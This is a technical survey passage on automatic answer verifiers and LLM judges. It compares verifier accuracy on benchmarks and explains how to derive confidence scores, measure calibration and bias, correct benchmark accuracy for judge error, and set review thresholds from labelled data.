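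Differences in label rules could account for some of these errors. If a question asks for a simplified formula, VerifierBench counts an equivalent but unsimplified one as wrong. xVerify's training data included many equivalent forms labelled as correct, which could teach a verifier to accept too many answers. Other VerifierBench rules are lenient. For example, if a question asks for the size of a decrease, an answer with a minus sign still counts as correct.

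With formulas, however, xVerify's main fault is rejecting correct answers. The published accuracy and F1 imply that xVerify-8B accepted about 19 correct formulas and made about 115 errors. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86 correct formulas, so xVerify must have rejected at least 67, which is more than half of its errors. The rule on simplification doesn't explain these rejections, because it would lead xVerify to accept wrong formulas. Chen and colleagues also meant xVerify to accept equivalent formulas, so it more likely failed to recognise that these were equivalent.

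The prompt can also affect a verifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran their verifiers on the hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark that another team released in May 2025. CompassVerifier-32B was 89.7% accurate with its own prompt and 86.8% with the benchmark's. The xVerify models did not follow the benchmark's prompt at all, although xVerify-8B was 83.2% accurate with its own.

### What verifiers miss across subjects

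Li and colleagues released a different benchmark, also called VerifyBench, in July 2025. It has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology at the level of university courses or academic competitions. The responses come from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and average 4,553 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response, and a third person reviewed the labels.

Each cell in the table gives a verifier's accuracy and then its recall, the share of correct responses it accepted. All three models received the full response. The first two could write at most eight tokens, while Qwen3-14B could write up to about 4,000, so it could reason before giving its verdict.

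| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 81.6% / 55.8% | 96.4% / 96.5% | 88.0% / 91.1% | 92.7% / 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% / 92.0% | 89.5% / 82.2% | 68.7% / 83.0% | 86.7% / 98.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 85.4% / 80.1% | 92.6% / 95.9% | 84.3% / 92.9% | 97.0% / 98.5% |

In mathematics, xVerify-8B rejected 44% of the correct responses, and the other xVerify models in the test rejected between 35% and 46%. This fits the results for formulas on VerifierBench. A verifier has to recognise when two formulas are equivalent. In one VerifierBench physics question, the target for a particle's path is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the response gives x = (3/2)y + 10, which is the same line solved for x.

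Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more of the correct mathematics responses than xVerify did, but it also accepted many wrong ones, so its accuracy was lower. Grading a benchmark with xVerify would therefore tend to understate a model's mathematical ability, while grading it with Qwen2.5-7B would tend to overstate it.

Li and colleagues suggest using a general model to find possibly correct responses and then a trained verifier to remove the wrong ones. This should reduce false positives, but it can't improve recall, because the verifier would still reject correct answers it fails to recognise.

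xVerify-9B was 89.1% accurate when it received only the extracted answer and 91.0% accurate when it received the full response. The difference could be larger for ordinary responses, because extraction was unusually easy here: QwQ-32B was instructed to put its answer in a box. A longer output limit made almost no difference to xVerify, which writes only a verdict. The Qwen3 models and two trained verifiers that explain their verdicts produced no usable verdict within eight tokens.

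### Results in 2026

*AutoVerifier* (August 2026) compares recent verifiers on four sets of labelled responses. Two are the ordinary and hard parts of the May 2025 VerifyBench, and a third, SCI-VerifyBench, covers scientific answers. The table shows the verifiers' accuracy.

| Verifier | VerifyBench (May 2025) | Hard part | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
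| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.3% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% |

CompassVerifier beats xVerify by 10 points on VerifierBench, which CompassVerifier's developers made, but by between 0.6 and 6.1 points on the other three benchmarks. Results on benchmarks made by others therefore matter when choosing a verifier.

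A general model with a suitable prompt now does about as well as CompassVerifier or better. The most accurate systems add exact computation. *CoSineVerifier* gives a 4-billion-parameter model a Python interpreter to calculate whether two expressions are equal. AutoVerifier combines GPT-5.4-Mini with small programs for recurring kinds of comparison, such as numbers with units. Its developers used 5,000 labelled examples to find common errors and kept a program only if it caused no new errors on those examples. On the benchmarks, these programs decided 32% of cases, and the language model decided the rest. Adding the programs raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.05%.

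AutoVerifier ranks first on all four sets, but it leads the next best system by only about three to six responses on each, which is less than the uncertainty in the labels. Its developers examined 80 cases in which the system disagreed with a benchmark and attributed 53 of them to faulty labels or ambiguity. If those cases are typical, about two thirds of the remaining disagreements are poor evidence of the verifier's accuracy. Some depend on a convention, such as whether 1 + 3.14 is acceptable when the target is 1 + π. It is wrong if the question asks for an exact result but may be fine in an applied problem.

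The comparison does not include BERT-as-a-Judge or any reranker. BERT-as-a-Judge's 97.7% on multiple choice comes from unfiltered responses, so it can't be compared with results on VerifierBench, which contains only responses that were hard for other models to grade.

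## Confidence from language model judges

An LLM judge normally writes a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". A program needs a confidence score to tell doubtful verdicts from clear ones. It can get one by reading the probabilities of the judge's tokens, asking for a confidence in the prompt, running the judge several times or analysing its written reasoning. These methods measure different things, so the same verdict can get 0.99 from one and 0.70 from another.

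### The probability of the verdict token

Suppose a prompt contains the armistice question, the target "1918" and the response "1918 or 1919", and asks the judge for YES or NO. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for turning the judge's next-token probabilities q into a score:

P(YES) = Σ q(YES tokens) / (Σ q(YES tokens) + Σ q(NO tokens))

The sums cover every token that expresses the verdict, such as "YES", "Yes" and "yes". If "YES" has a probability of 0.50, "Yes" 0.10 and "NO" 0.30, the score is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. Qwen3-Reranker does the same calculation with one token for yes and one for no. The written verdict would be YES whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99, so the verdict alone can't rank the accepted responses.

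The score shows how strongly the model favours one verdict at that point in the text. A judge that consistently misreads a type of response can give the wrong verdict a very high score.

Companies' APIs also limit access to token probabilities, as *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) documents. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it returns at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google stopped providing token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for any Claude model. If no form of "NO" is among the returned tokens, the formula gives exactly 1, and many different responses tie for the top score.

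### When the judge reasons first

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict. If x is the prompt, r the reasoning and v the verdict, then

P(v | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

The left side is the probability of verdict v averaged over all the explanations the judge might write. The verdict token's probability is P(v | x, r), which covers only the explanation the judge did write. Suppose seven in ten explanations would end with "so the response matches" and three in ten with "so it does not match". Either ending almost completely determines the verdict, so the token's probability is about 0.9999 in both cases, even though the judge accepts this response only 70% of the time. The token restates the explanation's conclusion, so its probability is the same whether the reasoning was careful or careless.

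*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured this effect on a fact-checking judge that had to choose between "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". The judge gave its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting". "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of those 57 responses.

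Leaving out written reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more informative, but it can make the verdicts worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing reasoning usually made judgments less consistent, although some of the strongest models stayed consistent on hard cases. Reasoning also helped several video verifiers compare sequences of events. A user could take the verdict from a run with reasoning and the confidence score from a run without it, but the two runs may disagree.

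### An expected rating

Some judges give a rating, for example from 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. G-Eval, a method from 2023, replaces the written rating with the average over the rating tokens:

expected rating = Σ_k k × P(k)

If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the expected rating is 4.2. The expected rating can differ between two responses that would both get a written 4.

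*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this average did better than the single most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated responses one at a time, the average gave better results without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning also narrowed the distribution over ratings, which fits the explanation above.

An expected rating is a grade and doesn't measure the judge's confidence. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both have an expected rating of 3, so a user who wants to find doubtful cases also has to keep the spread of the distribution.

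The same calculation can refine a confidence that the judge writes as a decimal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stops the output after "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits:

c = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so the confidence is always between 0.05 and 0.95. With probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, it is 0.92.

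### A confidence stated in words

Any model can be prompted for a confidence from 0 to 100, but the number is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when prompted only for a percentage, so their scores are too uniform to rank answers reliably.

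Larger models vary more in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the result is a reason to measure a judge's calibration even when its accuracy is known.

A model may also state a sensible confidence without acting on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, with 1 point for a right answer and a stated penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10 points, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or 91%. The models kept answering almost everything, even with a penalty of 100. When the researchers applied the rule themselves, using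 the models' stated confidence, the average score of Gemini 3 Flash on very hard questions rose from −0.52 to −0.17. This suggests asking a judge for its confidence and applying the cut-off in code, instead of telling it to accept only when it is sure.

### Agreement across repeated runs

If a judge accepts a response in seven of ten runs, the user can take 0.7 as its confidence. Unlike the verdict token's probability, this fraction estimates P(v | x) averaged over the explanations the judge could write. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.14 here, and ten runs take ten times as much computation as one.

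Agreement across repeated runs can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, such as always accepting "1918 or 1919" as a match. A judge can also give different reasons for the same verdict. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges checked whether texts followed instructions. On tasks such as counting words, their verdicts were stable, but the stability of their reasoning was as low as about 19%.

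*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with other signals of correctness for GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and a true/false token probability at 0.19. But stated confidence had a better risk-coverage curve than agreement, with an area of 0.30 against 0.44 (lower is better). With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance.

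Using different models instead of repeated runs helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question. A unanimous verdict is wrong only 1.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same errors. Real panels can be closer to the second case than users expect. Xu's panel of three chose a direction on conflicting evidence in 27 cases and was unanimous in 14 of them. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

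### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three of these methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. The study first appeared in August 2025, and newer models have since superseded the 14 it tested. Each judge chose a response without seeing a target answer. Its confidence was a number it stated, the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority, or the probability of the chosen option's token. The study reported token probabilities for only eight models.

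| Judge | Accuracy (stated-confidence prompt) | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

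Stated confidence was the best calibrated of the three measures for six of the eight models that had all three, mostly because the other two measures were even more extreme. If GPT-4.1's token probabilities were too high throughout, they must have averaged about 98%, although only 63% of its choices were right. Reasoning before the verdict probably doesn't explain these high probabilities, since the published prompts ask for the choice before the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 does reason first, yet its token probabilities averaged at most 85%, so a reasoned verdict is not always near-certain.

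High stated confidence was still somewhat informative. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale in 38% of its verdicts, and 83% of those verdicts were right.

The lowest accuracies are hard to interpret. Guessing between two responses should give 50%, and reversing every choice would improve a judge that was right only 20% of the time. The paper may have used a stricter scoring rule, such as counting a choice as right only if the judge repeats it after the responses swap places, but it does not describe one. If it did use such a rule, the calibration errors would be too high, because they would compare the judge's confidence in one choice with its success on two.

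#### Combining judges with a fuser

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose a "fuser", another language model that reads the judges' choices, confidences and explanations before making its own choice. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86.3% and ECE fell to 0.064. A majority vote of the judges had 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.108.

The result depends heavily on the fuser, and only four of the 12 fusers were more accurate than the majority vote. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser (68.6% accuracy, ECE of 0.214) than as a judge. But ten runs of DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 85.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.072, with three fewer pairs judged correctly than the best fuser. Since the researchers found the best fuser by comparing all 12 on the same 350 pairs, its lead may not hold on new data.

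### Newer judges

Hsiao measured the stated confidence of more recent models on 2,700 examples from nine tasks. The judges had to decide whether a text was faithful to its source. The baseline prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and included a guide to what the numbers mean. The extended prompt added a warning that the judge had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. Hsiao measured calibration error with a version of ECE that puts the same number of responses in each bin.

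| Judge | Balanced accuracy, baseline | Calibration error, baseline | Calibration error, extended prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 0.127 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 0.131 | 0.112 |

With the baseline prompt, all the newer models in the table were less well calibrated than GPT-4o. With the extended prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-4o. The newer models' errors are much smaller than most of those on JudgeBench, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the models.

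Nearly all the improvement came from the warning. On the newer models it cut the calibration error by 3.6 points, while arguing both sides made almost no difference on its own. The extended prompt lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on the older models and raised it by 0.7 on the newer ones. The warning acts a little like a calibration map that needs no labels, so it could also overshoot if the judge is almost always right and has no overconfidence to correct, as may happen when matching short answers.

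Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval on four GPT models that rated summaries. Agreement between stated confidence and expert ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's fluctuated. On the two newest models, stated confidence also held up better on the more subjective criteria. But the limit on returned tokens fell from 20 to five between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Five tokens may not cover all five ratings if some tokens are other words or spellings, so the lower limit could explain part of the change.

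### Signals from the written reasoning

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) estimates a judge's confidence from the explanation the judge has already written. The judge is prompted to list the claims, check each one against a source document and combine the results into a verdict. A program then extracts three main signals from the explanation.

- *Step-verdict alignment* is the share of reasoning steps with a conclusion whose conclusion supports the final verdict.
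- *Claim-level margin* is the share of claims on the majority side. It is 1 if all the claims were supported or all were unsupported, and 0.5 for an even split.
- The *evidence grounding score* is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

The program also counts words, hedges such as "however", negations and quotations. A logistic regression then combines all seven features into the estimated probability that the verdict is right:

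confidence = σ(b + w_1 z_1 + … + w_7 z_7)

Each z is a standardized feature, and each w is a weight that the researchers fit to labelled verdicts. They used Platt scaling to get the final probabilities.

They tested the method on SummEval (news summaries), FEVER (claims about Wikipedia text) and SciFact (biomedical claims). The table shows how well each score separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

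| Judge | SummEval, token probability | SummEval, VERDI | FEVER, token probability | FEVER, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 0.755 | – | 0.662 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

On SciFact, VERDI reached 0.910 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.798 with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini returns no token probabilities while reasoning, and turning the reasoning off would remove the text VERDI needs. GPT-4.1-mini does return token probabilities, but at least 99.4% of them were above 0.999 when the judge wrote its output in JSON.

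An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to have higher token probabilities than right ones. Such a score is still informative if it is reversed. On SummEval, reversing the token probability of Qwen3.5-27B would raise its AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, slightly above VERDI's 0.637. Qi and colleagues fitted VERDI to labels but used the token probabilities as they were, so the comparison favours VERDI. However, nobody would know to reverse the score without labels, and on FEVER reversing it would hardly help.

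VERDI did at least as well with a single run as a sampling method did with five samples. On 500 examples from each dataset, VERDI scored 0.667 on SummEval and 0.737 on FEVER, while the sampling method scored 0.652 and 0.582.

#### What the signals miss

The researchers explain this by saying that a mistaken judge often contradicts its own reasoning. That explanation is incomplete, because 59% of the errors on FEVER had a step-verdict alignment of at least 0.8. In a separate test on FEVER, alignment alone had an AUROC of 0.529, compared with 0.690 for the four simple counts and 0.750 for all seven features. The counts therefore accounted for much of the performance, and they depend on a judge's writing style. Weights fitted to the company's own data reached an AUROC of only 0.517 on SummEval.

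Disagreement between steps can also be correct. If the target is "1914, 1916, 1918" and the response is "1914, 1917, 1918", two parts match and one doesn't, so the judge should reject the response. Only one of the three steps supports that verdict, so the alignment is 0.33. The published example has the same structure but gives the alignment as 0.67, which does not fit the definition. For a one-part target such as "1918", there is only one claim to check, so the claim-level margin is always 1.

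Token probabilities are also sometimes useful. On seven in-house grading tasks at Indeed, the job-search company where the researchers work, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.602 and 0.995. VERDI did better on the three tasks that required checking facts or relevance against a document, with AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.915. Token probabilities did better at detecting whether a text contained any claims, with an AUROC of 0.912 compared with VERDI's 0.806.

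### When the judge has a target answer

Chandak and colleagues found that giving judges a target answer makes them much more accurate. It should also reduce overconfidence, since 98% confidence is far too high for a judge that is right 63% of the time but correct for one that is right 98% of the time. The judges in the JudgeBench study and in Hsiao's tests had no target, so calibration errors may be smaller in answer matching than in those tests.

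A judge can still use its own knowledge when it is given a target answer. If the target is "1918" but the judge's training favours "1919", it might reject a response of "1918". If the target is wrong, the same tendency would make it accept a correct response that the benchmark counts as an error. Judges that saw only the target answers gave an average score of about 0.3, not near 0, to the 26 correct answers that EVOUNA had marked as wrong. They may have been using their own knowledge, although lenient matching could also explain the scores.

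Judges don't always follow the evidence they have. Xu had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and the prompt offered "conflicting" as a verdict. On claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled for or against the claim 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side 33 times, and its list included evidence for the other side in 23 of those cases. Judges might override a target answer less often, because it is a much simpler instruction than a list of mixed evidence.

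The reasoning in a response can also sway a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of one set of answers when it saw the answers alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. About 36% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 57% to 91%. Such low accuracy suggests that the judge had no target answer to check against. Having one should limit the effect.

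A user can measure how often a judge overrides the target by replacing correct targets with false ones. If the response is "1918" and the user changes the target from "1918" to "1919", a judge that only matches texts should switch from accept to reject. A judge that still accepts is relying on its own belief. The test is most informative on questions that the judge can answer by itself, because its belief then conflicts with the false target. In *SLMJury* (2026), each judge receives the question, the target and the response, and gives one verdict within 10 tokens and another after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Collecting both verdicts with false targets would show whether reasoning makes overrides more common.

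### Biases that shift confidence

A bias towards some feature of the response, such as its length or formatting, can change the confidence without changing the verdict. Suppose neat formatting adds 1 to the logit of YES. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.73, while a score of 0.98 becomes 0.99, so the bias most affects the doubtful cases, which a confidence score should identify. Repeating the run doesn't reveal the bias, because the formatting is the same every time.

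The direction of a bias can differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) measured biases in five models. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer responses (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Style had the largest effect, from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text. Position had an effect of at most 0.04. The study measured choices between responses, so the effect on a judge's confidence in a single response could be different.

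### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommended three checks for LLM judges in October 2026. One is to score the same output several times and measure the variance. High variance suggests that the grading instructions are ambiguous, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

The second check compares the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa, where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance:

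κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If 90% of responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong found lenient judges in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, where 14 models judged feedback on faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. If 90% of responses were correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would have 89% agreement but a kappa of only 0.25. A study of 21 judges by Norman and two co-authors (2026) found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on one benchmark.

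The third check uses several judges. Each judge can score one criterion, so that good writing does not raise the score for accuracy, or two or more different models can score the same output. Google also warns that judges may overrate outputs from their own model family. A panel from one family could agree on an inflated score because its judges' errors are correlated.

All three checks concern the scores or verdicts themselves. A judge could pass them and still be wrong on a third of the verdicts it gives with 0.9 confidence, so anyone relying on that number also has to compare it with human labels.

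## Thresholds, human review and corrected accuracy

The base rate affects the error in a benchmark score as well as the chance that an accepted response is correct.

### What an accepted answer is worth

*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct. For A-VERT with its best reranker, Aguirre and colleagues report a precision of 0.984, a recall of 0.987 and a balanced accuracy of 0.956. The last two figures give the *specificity*, the share of wrong responses that the verifier rejects:

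specificity = 2 × 0.956 − 0.987 = 0.925

If π is the base rate, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

Solving this for π gives about 82%. Both results assume that the published figures pool all the responses and treat "correct" as the positive class.

The table shows what the same recall and specificity would mean at other base rates.

| Responses that are correct | Accepted responses that are correct | Rejected responses that are wrong | Accuracy measured by the verifier |
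|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.2% | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| 82% | 98.4% | 94.0% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 44.0% |
| 20% | 76.7% | 99.6% | 25.7% |
| 5% | 40.9% | 99.9% | 12.1% |

Nearly a quarter of the accepted responses are wrong at a base rate of 20%, and most are wrong at 5%. The lower rate matters to developers who use a verifier's verdicts as rewards on problems their model can rarely solve. Real precision could be even lower, because a harder benchmark may also produce more near misses, which would reduce specificity.

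### Why gaps between models shrink

The last column of the table follows from a simple formula, in which θ is the true accuracy:

measured rate = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = 0.075 + 0.912 × θ

A model with 40% true accuracy scores 44.0%, and one with 90% scores 89.6%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 45.6. The gap between any two models shrinks by the same factor, 0.912, which is recall + specificity − 1, or *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often.

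Scores are too high when true accuracy is below about 85% and too low when it is above that. In A-VERT's own test, the share of correct answers was close to 85%, so false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out in the overall score.

### Correcting the score

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

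For a measured rate of 44.0%, the corrected rate is (0.440 − 0.075) / 0.912, or 40%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from human labels, so the corrected score needs a wider confidence interval than the raw one. Lee and colleagues use the variance

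variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where p is the measured rate on n test responses, q₁ is recall and q₀ is specificity. People have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong responses to estimate these two rates. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 responses, 40% of them correct, and people have labelled 100 responses of each kind. With A-VERT's error rates, the 95% interval around the corrected score is about ±4.9 points. The usual interval around the raw score is only ±3.1 points, but it runs from 40.9% to 47.1% and misses the true accuracy. The published method also includes small-sample adjustments. In simulations of a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, its intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the usual intervals almost never did.

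Someone with 200 human labels could also ignore the verifier and report the accuracy of those 200 responses. At a true accuracy of 40%, the interval would be ±6.8 points, compared with about ±3.3 points if the labels were used to correct A-VERT's verdicts on a very large test set. A weaker judge may not be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and for all seven, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected verdicts.

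### When error rates differ between models

The correction still works if the base rate changes between the labelled sample and the test, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time. The verifier has its usual specificity of 0.925 on the first model's wrong answers, but only 0.80 on the second model's, because more of the second model's wrong answers are near misses. The measured scores are 62.2% and 67.2%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60.0% and 65.5%, so the second model's false lead grows from 5.0 to 5.5 points. The correction divides the difference between the measured scores by J, so with a J of 0.3, a false lead of 5 points would become almost 17.

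*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead in points, with 95% intervals, using Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
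| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's responses and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction therefore made the worse model look better by 33 points, and the true value fell well outside the interval. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

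PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (acceptance rate on the test − acceptance rate on the labelled sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ falls towards 0 and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ did best overall, although it overestimated the lead in biology. It needs labelled responses from each model. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version is biased if the labelled sample and the test have different base rates.

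Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small difference doesn't make it safe to do so. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still put the wrong model ahead with confidence. A-VERT's J is much higher than any in that study, which limits the amplification, but nobody has published its error rates separately for each model it graded.

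The correction can also fail for a single model:

- In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, it overcompensated because the error rates came from a full test set and the corrected scores from easier parts of it (*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that the order of the judges mostly survived).
- A study of recommendation systems had only three labels for estimating specificity on its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates there fell below zero, as *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports.
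- If a judge flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch where the judge had flagged none, and the formula gave an estimate of zero or less.

### Setting a threshold on labelled verdicts

Correction improves the overall score but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. To reduce wrong verdicts, a user can keep only the high-confidence ones and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. The confidence threshold should come from labelled data.

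*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure for LLM judges that choose between two responses. The procedure works equally well for accept-or-reject verdicts with any confidence score, including A-VERT's score gap.

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and the acceptable chance of missing that target, such as 10%.
2. Label a random sample of the responses to be graded.
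3. List the thresholds to test, from strictest to loosest, before looking at the errors.
4. At each threshold, count the verdicts kept and the errors among them, and calculate an exact upper limit for the true error rate.
5. Stop at the first threshold whose upper limit exceeds the target, and use the one before it.

For a threshold t that keeps n verdicts with k errors, the upper limit is the largest error rate R for which k or fewer errors would still be reasonably likely:

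upper limit = the largest R with P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ 0.10

The table applies this to an invented sample of 400 labelled verdicts.

| Smallest gap kept | Verdicts kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% | continue |
| 0.85 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 3.5% | continue |
| 0.70 | 240 | 6 | 2.5% | 4.3% | continue |
| 0.50 | 320 | 12 | 3.8% | 5.5% | stop |

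The user would set the threshold at 0.70 and keep 60% of the verdicts. Someone who looked only at the observed error rate would choose 0.50, where the error rate on new data could easily exceed the target. The first threshold also has to keep enough verdicts, because even with no errors it takes 45 to bring the upper limit on the error rate below 5%, and 230 to bring it below 1%.

Jung and colleagues measured the difference on a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human preferences. They tested each method on 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing the threshold by GPT-4's observed error rate met the target in 47.5% of splits. Their procedure, with a series of three judges, met it in 90.8% and kept almost as many verdicts (55.7% compared with 57.7%). Setting the threshold at a confidence of 0.9, which would be right if GPT-4's scores were calibrated, met the target in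 42.0%.

### What the guarantees require

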